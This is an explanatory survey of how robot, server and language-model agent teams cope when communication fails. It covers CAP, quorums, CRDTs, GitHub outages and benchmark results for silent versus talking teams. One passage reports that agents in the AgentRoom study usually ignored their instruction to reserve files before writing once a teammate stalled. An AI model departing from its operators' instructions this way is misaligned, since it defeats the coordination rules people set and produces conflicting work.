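Robots that can't hear each other may all make the same choice. In *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication*, Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) asked whether some randomness could prevent this without doing much harm when communication works. In their model, each agent chooses one facility to cover. The group earns each covered facility's value once, however many agents choose it.

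Agents that can see their teammates' choices score each facility by how much they would add to the group's total by covering it, so a facility that a teammate already covers is worth nothing. Agents that cannot communicate score each facility as if they had no teammates, so if they all prefer the same one, they all go there. When agents can communicate and each makes its best choice, they are guaranteed to settle on at least half of the best possible total. Without communication, the guarantee drops to 1/n of that total for n agents.

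An earlier kind of randomized method guarantees silent groups an average of about 63% of the best possible total. But agents using it ignore what their teammates do, so they gain nothing when communication returns.

Hill, Collins and Brown use a rule that works with or without communication. An agent picks each option with a probability proportional to

e^(score ÷ τ)

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. At a temperature close to zero, the agent almost always takes the option with the highest score. At a very high temperature, it chooses almost equally among all of them.

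They proved that for any fixed task, some temperature brings the group as close as its operator wants to the best total score when communication works, and still gives it an expected score above zero when communication fails. The second part of this guarantee is weak because the expected score could be very low. It is above zero because, at any temperature above zero, the group has some chance of making the best combination of choices.

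In one example, 100 agents share a central facility worth 1, which one agent always covers. Each of the other 99 can choose the center, a facility of its own worth 0.75, another worth 0.25, or any of 25 minor ones worth 0.01 each. The best total is 1 + 99 × 0.75 = 75.25. Silent agents that don't randomize all go to the center and earn 1, or 1.3% of the best total. When agents randomize at a temperature of 0.107, communicating agents still earn about 97% of the best total, but silent agents earn only about 10%.

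The guarantee gets weaker as the number of choices grows. At a temperature of 0.75, silent agents in this example would earn 41% of the best total if there were no minor facilities, 12% with 25 minor facilities each, and 3% with 1,000. Each minor facility is an unlikely choice, but together they attract nearly all the agents. Lowering the temperature keeps agents away from the minor facilities but sends them back to the center. Hill, Collins and Brown proved that for any rule for setting the temperature, there are tasks in which the silent group's score is arbitrarily close to zero.

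A convention would do far better than randomizing in this example. If the 99 agents had agreed beforehand to leave the center alone and each take its own 0.75 facility, they would earn the full 75.25 with or without messages. Randomizing is more useful when agents can't make such an agreement, for instance because they don't know in advance which facilities will exist.

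## Computer systems that are split by a network failure

A rescue robot can often act on old information with little harm, but a bank that relies on an old balance may pay out money the account no longer holds. Banks, airlines and websites keep copies of the same data, called *replicas*, on several servers, so that the service keeps running if one machine fails and users can reach a copy nearby. When one server accepts a change, it must send the change to the others.

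If the network between the replicas fails, every server may still be running, but changes on one side can't reach the other. The copies then become increasingly different, much as the two rooms of averaging sensors settled on different answers when their bridge failed.

### The CAP theorem

In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. The initials of the three properties gave the *CAP theorem* its name. In 2002, Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it for the simplest kind of shared data, a single value that clients can read and overwrite. They gave each property an exact meaning:

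- Consistency means that the servers behave like one machine that handles requests one at a time. A read that begins after a write has finished must return the value written, or a later one.
- Availability means that every request that reaches a working server eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance means that both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages between servers.

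The theorem covers an *asynchronous* network, in which servers have no clocks and messages can take any length of time. No algorithm for such a network can guarantee both consistency and availability in every case, including when the network loses messages.

The proof needs only two servers and one write. Suppose servers A and B both store a price of $10, and the network loses every message between them. A client tells A to change the price to $12. A must respond eventually, so it confirms the change without hearing from B. A second client then asks B for the price, and B must respond too. But B has received exactly the messages it would have received if nobody had changed the price, in which case the only correct answer is $10. So B answers $10 after the change to $12 has finished, and the system is inconsistent. The proof does not depend on how the servers work, so no design can avoid this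 result.

Clocks help a little, because without them a server can't distinguish a lost message from a slow one. Gilbert and Lynch showed that an always-available system without clocks can't guarantee consistency even when no messages are lost. If servers have clocks and know the longest possible delay, they can wait that long and then answer with the last value they have. Clients then get out-of-date answers only when the network has lost a message.

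### How people misread it

*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) describes a version of the theorem in which a system can be both consistent and available while the network works, but has to give up one of them when it doesn't. This is better than the common summary, "pick two of three", which implies that a designer could decide not to have partitions. The choice between consistency and availability can also differ from one operation to the next. During a partition, a shop could keep showing its catalog but stop taking payments.

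"Available" has an unusual meaning here as well. The theorem demands a response from every working server, even one that has lost contact with all the others, but it sets no time limit. A database that serves nearly all its users through a partition therefore counts as unavailable if one isolated server turns requests away, whereas a database that takes a week to answer counts as available. Kleppmann points out that the proof also needs partitions that might never end. If every partition ends eventually, a server can wait for the repair before it answers, and so technically meets both guarantees. (Its users may see things differently.)

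A network partition still allows weaker kinds of consistency. Many systems guarantee only that all copies of the data will eventually match once changes stop and messages get through again.

### Three servers against two

The usual way to protect consistency is the *majority rule*. Suppose a database has five servers, and a change counts only when at least three of them have stored it. If a partition leaves three servers on one side and two on the other, the three can keep accepting changes. The two can't collect three confirmations, so they reject any changes sent to them.

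The rule works because any two groups of three servers out of five have at least one server in common. Two sides can't both have a majority, and any later majority includes at least one server that stored the latest change. A client can therefore get the current value by reading from three servers and taking the newest version. When the network recovers, the two servers that were cut off copy the changes they missed. They accepted no changes of their own during the split, so there are no conflicts to resolve.

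Clients who can reach only the smaller side can't change anything until the network recovers. If the five servers split into groups of two, two and one, no client can. Adding a sixth server wouldn't help, because a majority would then be four, and the system could still tolerate the loss of only two.

If both sides carried on, each could act correctly on its own copy of the data and still cause damage. Suppose an account holds $100 and each side approves a withdrawal of $80. The bank has now paid out $160, and reconnecting the servers won't recover the money. Engineers call this *split brain*.

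The majority rule also requires the servers to agree on how many of them there are. Suppose servers D and E are joining a group of A, B and C. A and B haven't yet received the update, so they count themselves as two out of three and choose a leader. C, D and E count themselves as three out of five and choose another. GitHub (2020), which hosts software projects, described what may have been a failure of this kind in its availability report for October of that year. Engineers had added new machines too quickly during a routine upgrade, and a cluster elected a second leader when it should have had only one. The incident lasted 2 hours and 32 minutes.

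### Work that needs no agreement

The majority rule stops the smaller side from making any changes, although some of them would be safe. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain which work can go on, using a result called the *CALM theorem* (for "consistency as logical monotonicity"). A program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is *monotonic*. This means that for any sets of facts S and T,

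if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T)

where P(S) is the set of conclusions the program draws from S. New facts can add conclusions but never withdraw one.

For example, databases have to detect deadlocks, in which one transaction is waiting for a second while the second is waiting for the first. A server that detects such a loop can report it immediately, because no later information will make the loop go away. Databases and other programs also have to delete an object once nothing refers to it. A server can't safely do this by itself, because another server may still hold a reference to the object. Similarly, a robot can announce that there is a survivor in room 12 as soon as it sees one, but it needs reports from all the other searchers before it can announce that nobody is left in the building.

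The CALM theorem is compatible with CAP because it defines consistency differently. Under CALM, a program is consistent if its final result is the same whatever order messages arrive in, even if some answers along the way are out of date. During a partition, a monotonic program may give incomplete answers, but it won't have to take any of them back.

A *conflict-free replicated data type*, or CRDT, applies this idea to stored data. It is a data structure whose copies always merge automatically into the same result, whatever order the changes arrive in. For example, servers A and B might both count visits to a website. Each server stores a tally for A and a tally for B, but adds only to its own.

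| | A's tally | B's tally | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both servers before the partition | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Server A after 4 more visits | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Server B after 2 more visits | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Both servers after merging | 9 | 5 | 14 |

To merge, the servers take the larger number in each column and then add the columns. This gives the correct total of 14, made up of the eight visits before the split and the four and two that the servers counted separately during it. Merging again doesn't change the result. If each server had stored only a total, one would have 12 and the other 10. Taking the larger total would lose two visits, and adding the totals would count the first eight twice.

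The counter can also go down if each server keeps a second set of tallies that counts subtractions and, like the first, only grows. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an Amazon shopping cart that works the same way, with one growing set of items added and another of items removed. But checkout still needs coordination, because a change that arrives after checkout would be lost.

### Selling the last seat

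A counter of this kind can't be relied on to stop at zero. If one seat is left on a plane and a partition splits the booking system, both sides still show a free seat and both can sell it. The seat is free only if nobody has bought it, and a server can't check that without the sales records from the other side.

Under the majority rule, only the larger side could sell the seat. The airline could instead let both sides sell it and compensate one of the customers. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe shops that compensate customers when they run out of stock, for example with an apology and a coupon.

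Another solution is to decide, before the network fails, which server may sell which seats. Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, shows that a choice with a single owner can go ahead during a partition, because nobody else can make a conflicting one. If ten seats are left, the airline could give six to one server and four to the other. However, one server may sell out and turn customers away while the other still has seats. Ownership is also not enough when a choice involves two owners. If two couples both want seats 12A and 12B, and each seat belongs to a different server, each couple could end up with one seat.

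Hellerstein also extends CAP from a single stored value to tasks in general. A task can stay available and consistent through a partition if there is always some later answer compatible with all the answers the separate sides give. In an election with three voters, a server that has two votes for the same candidate can announce the winner, because the third vote can't change the result. A server with only one vote can safely report "no winner yet". It would have to rule out any further votes before giving a final answer of "no winner", and whether this is possible depends on who controls those votes.

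### A break of 43 seconds

GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes how the company's main data center on the US East Coast lost its connection to the network hub there during work to replace failing optical equipment. The connection came back after 43 seconds, but service remained degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

GitHub ran software at several sites that chose, by majority rule, which databases should accept changes. When the main data center was cut off, the remaining sites formed a majority and put databases on the West Coast in charge, as designed. But the East Coast databases had accepted several seconds of changes that had not reached the West Coast, and the majority rule did not protect those changes.

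When the connection returned, applications started sending new changes to the West Coast, so each coast soon had changes that the other lacked. By the time engineers were looking for a way to switch back, the West Coast had taken nearly 40 minutes of new changes, and switching back would have put data at risk. But while the West Coast databases stayed in use, many users couldn't use the site, because applications in the East couldn't work with the delay of sending each database request across the country. GitHub chose to protect the data and accept a longer outage.

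| Time since the break began | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 43 seconds | The connection returned, and applications began writing to the West Coast |
| 1 hour 49 minutes | GitHub had started restoring databases from backups |
| 12 hours 20 minutes | The East Coast was in charge again, but dozens of copies were hours out of date |
| 17 hours 32 minutes | The copies had caught up |
| 24 hours 11 minutes | GitHub had cleared the backlog |

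The backups were several terabytes in size and stored remotely, so copying, unpacking and loading them took hours. GitHub tested its restore procedure every day but had never needed to rebuild an entire cluster this way. The restored copies then had to catch up while new changes kept arriving, and they fell further behind as people in Europe and the United States started work. They caught up only after GitHub added more servers to share the load.

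GitHub had also paused some services to protect the data, which left more than five million notifications to other software and 80,000 website builds waiting. About 200,000 of the notifications expired before GitHub processed them, and the system dropped them.

The initial conflict was small, with one of the busiest database clusters holding 954 changes that had never reached the West Coast. GitHub still had to work out which of these it could merge automatically and which it would have to ask users about. Some users had already solved the problem by making the same change again.

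How much work it takes to reconcile the two sides therefore depends heavily on what each did while they were apart, and on what happened before anyone noticed the conflict. Two copies of the visit counter need almost no work, however long the partition lasts. The experiments on robots and trained teams mostly measure performance while communication is poor, so they would not detect problems after reconnection like GitHub's.

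### From servers to language-model agents

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that teams of language models face many of the same problems as networked computers. Each agent sees only part of the situation, works at the same time as the others, coordinates by sending messages, and can fail.

The researchers gave teams of up to five agents sets of 20 programming tasks, some of which depended on others. When agents chose their own tasks, they overwrote each other's files and started tasks before earlier ones were ready. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance. The agents could message each other in both cases, so the improvement came from giving each task an owner. But teams with assigned tasks spent longer waiting for their slowest member.

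The CAP proof applies unchanged to AI agents, because it relies only on one side having no information about the other. A capable agent might correctly guess what its teammates did during a partition, but it can't guarantee that its guess is right.

The CALM theorem also helps determine what agents can do separately. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, applies it to a shared notebook. Agents that only add findings don't need to coordinate, but agents that edit or withdraw each other's entries do. Adding findings without coordinating is safe for the notebook itself, but not for every decision that agents base on it. For example, if an agent starts a task because nobody else has claimed it, the next entry could be another agent's claim to that task.

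In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) had up to five agents write code in a shared CRDT document. The document never failed to merge in 600 runs, half of which had agents working in parallel. But a merged document could still contain code that didn't work, for example because two agents had declared the same variable. Pugachev checked 60 runs and estimated that roughly 5–10% had such conflicts, but also reported rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, so the true rate is unclear.

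To claim a task, each of Pugachev's agents writes its name next to it, waits 50 milliseconds and checks that the name is still there. If another agent's claim takes longer than that to arrive, both agents start work. If a network failure separated two agents, both would start work every time they claimed the same task.

Merging agents' separate results can also lose work. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) had two agents build the same financial ledger separately, then merged their files, keeping the later version when both agents had written the same file. The merged programs scored 0.456 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.669 for pairs that shared a workspace and could reserve files. Cho and Lee trace the problem to the merge, in which one agent's main file silently replaced the other's, so a better merge might have saved more of the work.

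The majority rule is harder to apply to AI agents. In Paxos, a widely used protocol for reaching agreement, a decision is permanent once a majority of servers has accepted it. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts this with language models, which keep revising their answers as they read each other's reasoning. If three of five agents agree on a plan and one of them then switches to another, the next majority may choose a different plan. The rule protects a decision only if the agent that belongs to both majorities sticks to it. Engineers could fix this by having ordinary software record the decision and prevent changes to it.

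Agents can also disagree even when every message arrives. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the meaning of a message can drift as agents pass it on, with no obvious error at any step. Servers can compare version numbers to find out whether their copies differ, but a similar check on agents' notes could miss a disagreement, because two agents may understand identical notes differently.

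Like the combined map in *AgentComm-Bench*, a CRDT that only adds facts will keep any false ones that agents add by mistake. An agent could add a correction, but the others would then have to decide which entry to believe.

Agents differ from servers mainly in that they can improvise instead of following a fixed protocol. A database server on the smaller side of a partition stops accepting changes because its program requires it to. Cho and Lee instructed their agents to reserve files before writing, but the agents typically departed from the instructions when a teammate stalled. A teammate on the other side of a partition would also seem to have stalled, and if the others took over its work while it was still running, the team would end up with two conflicting versions.

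Improvisation can also make reconnection easier. In Pugachev's system, a separate agent reads the error messages from the merged code and tries to repair the conflicts, a job that GitHub's engineers had to do largely by hand. But most teams have no such procedure. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8*, found that the early language-model teams stopped when something failed, often after a fixed number of attempts. Files are also easier to repair than actions such as payments, because if agents on both sides of the split have paid the same invoice, somebody has to ask for the money back.

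## Language-model teams that are not allowed to talk

Several groups of researchers have run the same team of language-model agents with and without messages to measure how removing communication affects performance. The loss ranged from nothing to more than two thirds of the team's score. Much of this variation comes from differences between the tasks, and some of it from what the experimenters left in place when they removed the messages.

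### What a silent agent still knows

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MECoBench*, describe the usual cycle in symbols, for agents that do household chores in a simulator. At each step, agent i first writes a message:

message of agent i = Pᵢ(Oᵢ, hᵢ, D, Mᵢ, G, I)

Here Oᵢ is what the agent sees, hᵢ is the list of its past actions, D is the recent conversation, Mᵢ is its notes to itself, G is the goal and I is whatever it knew at the start. Pᵢ is the rule for turning all this into a message. Once every agent has written, each one chooses an action:

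action of agent i = πᵢ(Oᵢ, C, hᵢ, Mᵢ, G, I, A)

C contains everyone's new messages, A lists the possible actions, and πᵢ is the agent's policy. The simulator then carries out the actions, sends the agents the results and starts the next step. A no-communication test deletes the first line, along with C and D. The remaining terms can still include a lot of information about teammates.

Tessera and colleagues built ALEM, a survival game in which each team consists of a warrior, a forager and a miner. On every turn, each model receives the rules, its last eight observations and actions, recent messages, its private notes and a description of its surroundings. It must reply with one action, and it can add a message of up to 400 characters and notes of up to 1,000 characters. The model's context resets after each turn, so anything missing from the next turn's input is lost.

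The description gives each teammate's position and health and marks joint tasks in view, such as a tree that three agents have to chop at the same time. A silent agent therefore knows where its teammates are and which nearby tasks require them, but not what they intend to do. It can presumably still ask for wood or food, because requesting and giving resources are ordinary game actions that work at any distance.

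Silent agents in *AgentWorld* can still hand each other items, because the experimenters disabled only the chat and message tools. Each agent also has a list of its teammates' usernames, which include their jobs in the published examples, so a lumberjack that can't ask who needs logs can still see that one teammate is a woodworker.

### Joint work and ordinary progress

Tessera and colleagues ran the no-message test on the hardest of ALEM's three difficulty settings. The table gives each score as a percentage of the available reward, with 95% confidence intervals for the teams that could talk.

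| Model | Runs | Type of reward | With messages | Without messages | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | Coordination | 17.5% (13.5–21.5) | 5.3% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | Ordinary progress | 13.8% (11.2–16.6) | 11.6% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | Coordination | 8.8% (6.9–10.9) | 3.8% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | Ordinary progress | 7.3% (5.9–8.9) | 8.3% | 114% |

Both silent teams' coordination scores are far below the interval for the same model with messages, so the loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. Their ordinary progress scores are inside the intervals, but ten runs are too few to rule out a real loss for Gemini's agents.

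Luck probably contributed little to any of these scores. The weakest model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, earned only 0.3% of the coordination reward and 1.3% of the ordinary reward, even when its agents could exchange messages. If agents acting at random score about as low as Llama did, subtracting their scores would lower Gemini's two retention figures by only one or two percentage points.

A combined score would have hidden most of the contrast. The game offers up to 159 points for coordination and 217 for ordinary progress. With the two added together, Gemini's team fell from about 58 points to 34 when communication was cut, keeping 58% of its score, while Gemma's fell from about 30 to 24, keeping 81%.

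Gemini's agents lost more partly because they had been making better use of their messages. Tessera and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, label a sample of messages from all three difficulty settings. About 39% of Gemini's messages proposed a joint target (31% for Gemma), 41% asked a particular teammate to do something (31% for Gemma), and 36% coordinated timing (22% for Gemma). On the hardest setting alone, only the difference in timing was statistically clear. Fewer than 2% of either model's messages on that setting contained a question, so the agents mostly announced plans and gave instructions instead of discussing them.

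A model that coordinates badly even with messages has less to lose when communication is cut. With messages, GPT-5.4's team made almost as much ordinary progress as Gemini's, at 11.8%, but earned only 4.2% of the coordination reward, no better than Gemini's team did without messages.

Coordination also depended on information about the joint tasks. In another test, Gemma's agents could talk and had the ordinary rules of the game, but not the rules for joint tasks or the markers that show where those tasks are. They had no reason to arrange a meeting at a rock, for example, because they didn't know it needed two miners. Their coordination score was 0.7%, compared with 3.8% for the silent team that had the rules and markers.

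Reducing the models' reasoning hurt ordinary progress more than cutting their messages did. Gemini's ordinary score fell to 10.3% with reasoning at its lowest setting, and Gemma's fell to 4.6% with reasoning off. Their coordination scores also fell, to 9.7% and 5.5%, but less than they did without messages.

Gemma also did better at the ordinary game when it played alone. In a version of the same world with no joint tasks or specialist roles, a single agent earned 12.8% of the ordinary reward, while the team of three earned 7.3% with messages and 8.3% without them. The comparison favors the single agent, because the team's world has resources that need several agents and actions that usually fail outside an agent's own role. Still, it suggests that the group contributes little to ordinary progress in ALEM.

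Teams of different models showed a milder form of the same pattern. Tessera and colleagues compared the scores of six mixed teams with the average of their members' scores in single-model teams. The mixed teams scored 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination and 1.1 points higher on ordinary progress. These agents could all talk, so something other than silence made joint work harder, perhaps differences in how the models planned or phrased messages.

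### Acting at once and handing over

Some of ALEM's joint tasks require agents to act in the same turn. Others are handovers, in which one agent starts a job and another has to finish it before a deadline. On the hardest setting, the deadline is three to six turns away.

Handovers should survive silence better, because they don't require exact timing. Suppose two agents are standing beside the same rock, and each strikes it on one turn in five, at moments the other can't predict. They strike together on 1/5 × 1/5 of turns, or one in 25. If the rock needs all three agents, they strike together on one turn in 125. But if one agent has started a handover and the other has six turns to finish it, the chance that the second agent strikes in time is

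1 − (4/5)⁶ = 74%

With three turns, it is 49%.

Handovers also leave a visible trace. Once one agent has started the job, a teammate that can see the rock can read how many turns remain in the rock's description. This gives the teammate information that the first agent couldn't send. An agent waiting to strike at the same moment as a teammate gets no such information.

Even teams that could talk struggled to act simultaneously. On tasks that give no reward unless everyone acts together, Gemini earned 18% of the available reward across the three difficulty settings, and the next-best models earned 9%. Handovers were easier for most models. Since these teams could exchange messages, the claim that silence harms simultaneous action more than handovers is inferred from how the tasks work, not measured.

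Other kinds of handover depend heavily on messages. Liu and colleagues tested each of their 96 household tasks in two forms. In the parallel form, agents can enter every room and work on separate parts of the job. In the sequential form, each agent can enter only its own rooms, so one has to pass objects to another. Removing messages lowered performance for every model shown, and much more in the sequential form. The gap between teams with and without messages also widened as teams grew.

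The difference may be that a half-mined rock stays where it is and shows a countdown, whereas an agent receiving a cup on its way from the kitchen to the bedroom has to know that the cup is coming and where to collect it. When Liu and colleagues replaced messages with a shared memory that every agent could read, their Qwen teams succeeded more often on parallel tasks but less often on sequential ones. They suggest that handovers may need explicit messages to get the timing and positions right.

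Some tasks also failed because an agent wrongly announced that the job was finished and the team stopped early. This happened in 1% to 1.5% of cases and lowered the success rate by 73.7% on parallel tasks and 40.9% on sequential ones. An agent that can't communicate can still make this mistake, but it can't pass it on to the rest of the team.

### A plan but no conversation

In one short *AgentWorld* task, a lumberjack cuts logs, a woodworker turns them into sticks, and a wizard combines five sticks with a bead to make a magic staff. One log makes four sticks, so the woodworker needs at least two logs. The team has 25 rounds, and in each round every agent makes one tool call, for example to harvest, craft or transfer an item. Without chat, the lumberjack has to work out how many logs to cut and whom to give them to.

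The published success rates, 52.0% with messages and 22.9% without, probably come from different sets of tasks. The first covers all 100 tasks that human annotators wrote, while the second is consistent with a subset of 35. On that subset, Shu and colleagues found that the team that could exchange messages succeeded on 19 of the 35 tasks (54.3%) in each of three runs.

If the baselines used the same subset, the best comparison is 19 successes with messages against 8 without, a retention of 42%. Random actions succeeded on about two tasks, and subtracting those from both counts lowers retention to (8 − 2) ÷ (19 − 2), or 35%. Both figures are close to the 44% and 37% calculated from the published percentages. A gap of 11 successes in 35 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

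Shu and colleagues also gave teams a human-written plan before each task, and the agents then carried out their parts without talking. These teams succeeded 17.6% of the time, which fits 6 successes in 34. The plans did not recover much of the loss, though they should have if messages mainly serve to divide up the work.

Shu and colleagues suggest that agents following a plan got stuck when a step depended on a teammate. Without messages, they couldn't check whether the teammate had finished or change the plan when one of its assumptions was wrong. Agents with no plan acted on what they saw. This explanation is plausible, but the difference is only about two tasks. With samples this small, the 95% intervals run from roughly 8% to 34% with the plan and from 12% to 39% without it, so the plan may have made no difference or even helped a little.

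The result is better evidence that a fixed plan can't replace conversation in these tasks. The talking team could respond to a missing log or a dead teammate, which the plan's writer may not have foreseen. A plan that also included instructions for failed deliveries might have worked better.

As in ALEM, agents depended on written information as well as on each other. When Shu and colleagues left the chat on but removed the guides to recipes, monsters and resource locations, success on the subset fell from 54.3% to 29.4%, not much higher than when they removed the chat instead.

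The talking teams also wasted some of their messages. Shu and colleagues sorted 61 communication errors by Gemini 3 Flash's agents into types, and 23 were stale or redundant messages, such as asking whether the sticks were ready after the wizard had already made the staff. A team that made fewer such mistakes would probably succeed more often when allowed to talk, and so its success rate would fall further when communication was cut.

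### A rescue that needed no messages

*Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) found that teams performed about as well without messages as with them. Agents running on GPT-4o mini searched a building for 35 victims and carried them one at a time to a hospital room. Teams that could send messages took 731 steps on average to rescue everyone (standard deviation 45), while teams that couldn't took 718 (standard deviation 35). Each average comes from only three runs on the easiest map.

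The silent team rescued all 35 victims about as fast as the talking one. Almutairi and colleagues attribute its small improvement of 12 steps to time saved by not talking, but that difference is well within the variation between runs.

The task helps to explain why. The talking team's average is identical to that of a separate test with five agents that all had the same job and could all carry victims, so the silent team probably had the same make-up. No agent needed another's skills or help to rescue a victim. If two agents headed for the same victim, one would waste a trip, but with 35 victims to find, it could soon find another.

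Results for other team sizes also show how easily the work divides. The total effort is the number of agents times the number of steps.

| Agents | Average steps to rescue everyone | Agents × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,903 | 3,805 |
| 3 | 1,310 | 3,929 |
| 4 | 904 | 3,617 |
| 5 | 731 | 3,653 |

The total hardly changed as the team grew, so five agents did the job about two and a half times as fast as two. If agents had often got in each other's way or searched the same rooms, the total would have risen. These teams could talk but didn't do it much. The team of five averaged 61 conversations and about 1,313 actions per run.

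The silent agents may also have received information from the simulator. According to the paper, it updates the environment after each action and notifies other agents of the outcome. If these notifications continued when the agents could not message each other, an agent could still learn that a teammate had rescued a victim.

Other changes did far more harm than stopping the agents from talking. Without access to their memories, the agents took 1,062 steps, probably because they searched the same places again. When they could see only adjacent rooms and got no help finding routes, they rescued just 14 victims before the limit of 2,000 steps. The task was therefore hard enough to show a drop in performance, but the agents' performance didn't depend on talking.

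Messages can also add little when another channel already carries the important information. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) describes teams in which a lead agent gives work to others. The experimenters gave every agent a tool for messaging any other. Teams running on OpenAI's Sol and Terra models scored about the same with the tool as without it, and teams running on Luna, a weaker model, lost 4.4 to 7.1 points by having it. Most messages were progress reports to the lead, which received each worker's results anyway. Removing the tool would therefore have cost the stronger teams nothing, although removing the lead's access to the results might have stopped them altogether. (A messaging tool doesn't guarantee that a team is worth having, either: in *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of coding agents with such a tool mostly did worse than one agent alone.)

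### Tests with newer models

The models in ALEM, *AgentWorld* and the rescue simulation are all older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and Google has since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 4. Newer models might need fewer messages because they are better at guessing what their teammates will do. They might also make better use of messages, in which case cutting communication would reduce their performance more.

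In *Sanzaru*, Li, An and Du (2026) tested seven models on a task where communication was only partly cut. Three agents have to defuse a bomb together, but one can't hear, one can't speak and one can't see, and each has only part of the information or authority the team needs. Teams succeeded in 49% of 1,512 attempts, and success rates for individual models ranged from 20% to 86%. The researchers traced about 60% of the failures to communication. Some teams worked out gesture codes or used Morse code, but agents also kept trying to use channels their teammates lacked, even though their instructions stated who could do what. An agent may therefore fail to adapt to a broken link even when it has been told about it.

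*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer et al., 2026) compared isolated and communicating groups of much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Each group had five copies of one model. Every agent received the same eight unknown mathematical functions but didn't know that the others had them too. It could test each function at eight points of its choice and then had to write code that predicted the function's value at other points. The agents either worked alone or had access to a message board, with no instruction to use it.

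A message board could help because five agents with eight tests each can pool 40 results per function. But the agents have to discover that they have the same functions, and ideally agree on which points to test, before they use up their tests.

Gemini 4 Argon gained the most. Its agents scored 0.943 out of 1 with the board and 0.629 without it, so isolation left them with 67% of their score. An agent that always predicts zero would score 0.5, however, and subtracting this floor gives

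(0.629 − 0.5) ÷ (0.943 − 0.5) = 29%

When isolated, Argon's agents lost most of their improvement over a trivial guess. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.113 and GPT-6 Astra lost 0.104. Most of the other ten models lost little or nothing, and four of them (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) never posted on the board.

Cutting communication also changed which model did best. Argon beat Sol and Astra when the agents could communicate, but scored lower than both when they couldn't. In the runs that Eichhorn and colleagues examined closely, Argon's agents asked each other to hold back their tests until they had agreed how to divide them. Astra's agents mostly tested on their own first and shared the results afterwards, when they had few tests left to coordinate.

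So newer models don't necessarily depend less on messages. In both this experiment and ALEM, the model that coordinated best through messages also lost the most without them. Single-agent scores would not have predicted this, since Argon did only slightly better alone than Claude Fable 5.1, which gained little from the board.

How much a group loses also depends on what each member can find out alone. Eichhorn and colleagues repeated the experiment with five of the models, including Sol and Astra but not Argon, and varied the number of tests. At 32 tests per function, the benefit of the board largely disappeared. Each agent then had almost as many results of its own as the whole group could pool at eight tests each.

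## Tasks on which separate language models lose little

A cut can remove only an advantage that messages provide, and some teams gain nothing by talking. A team's advantage over a single agent has two parts:

advantage of a talking team = gain from extra agents + gain from messages

The gain from extra agents is the silent team's score minus the single agent's. The gain from messages, which is lost when communication is cut, is the talking team's score minus the silent team's.

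Adding agents and letting them communicate can each lower accuracy. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-analyzed nine published studies that compared teams with simpler alternatives. One of them, by Choi and colleagues, covered 14 combinations of models and tests. A single model answering once averaged 67.0% accuracy. When five copies answered separately and software took a majority vote, accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points, to 74.7%. When the five copies debated after giving those first answers, accuracy fell to 71.5%. Cutting communication before the debate would therefore have raised accuracy by about 3 points.

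Voting helps because separate copies don't always make the same mistakes. If each of five copies is right 67% of the time and their errors are independent, at least three are right 79.5% of the time. The actual gain was smaller, probably because copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions.

Across the nine studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 of the comparisons that also included a silent group. In 53 of those, the team was no better than the silent group. (Six of the nine studies are skeptical audits, so the proportion may be lower elsewhere.)

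### Six benchmarks and five structures

The scaling study by Kim and colleagues, which appeared in December 2025 and was later revised, compares 260 configurations. Each combines a language model, a benchmark and one of five structures. The structures are a single agent, independent agents, teams whose members debate as equals, teams with a coordinator, and hybrids with both a coordinator and direct messages. The models come from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families, and all are now well behind the best.

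The table gives average success rates. Three of the figures for independent agents are approximate, because they come from published percentage changes.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Debating team | Team with coordinator | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | About 55% | 60.9% | 63.1% | 60.4% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | About 21% | 34.7% | 31.9% | Not reported |
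| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | About 56% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% | 34.6% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 32.2% | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Financial analysis is the only benchmark on which teams did much better than one agent. Teams with a coordinator scored 28 points higher than a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. But independent agents also gained about 20 points, so messages between agents account for at most 8 of the 28. The work suits several agents because one can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at the company's operations. A single agent has to do these tasks in turn, and its searches were shallower.

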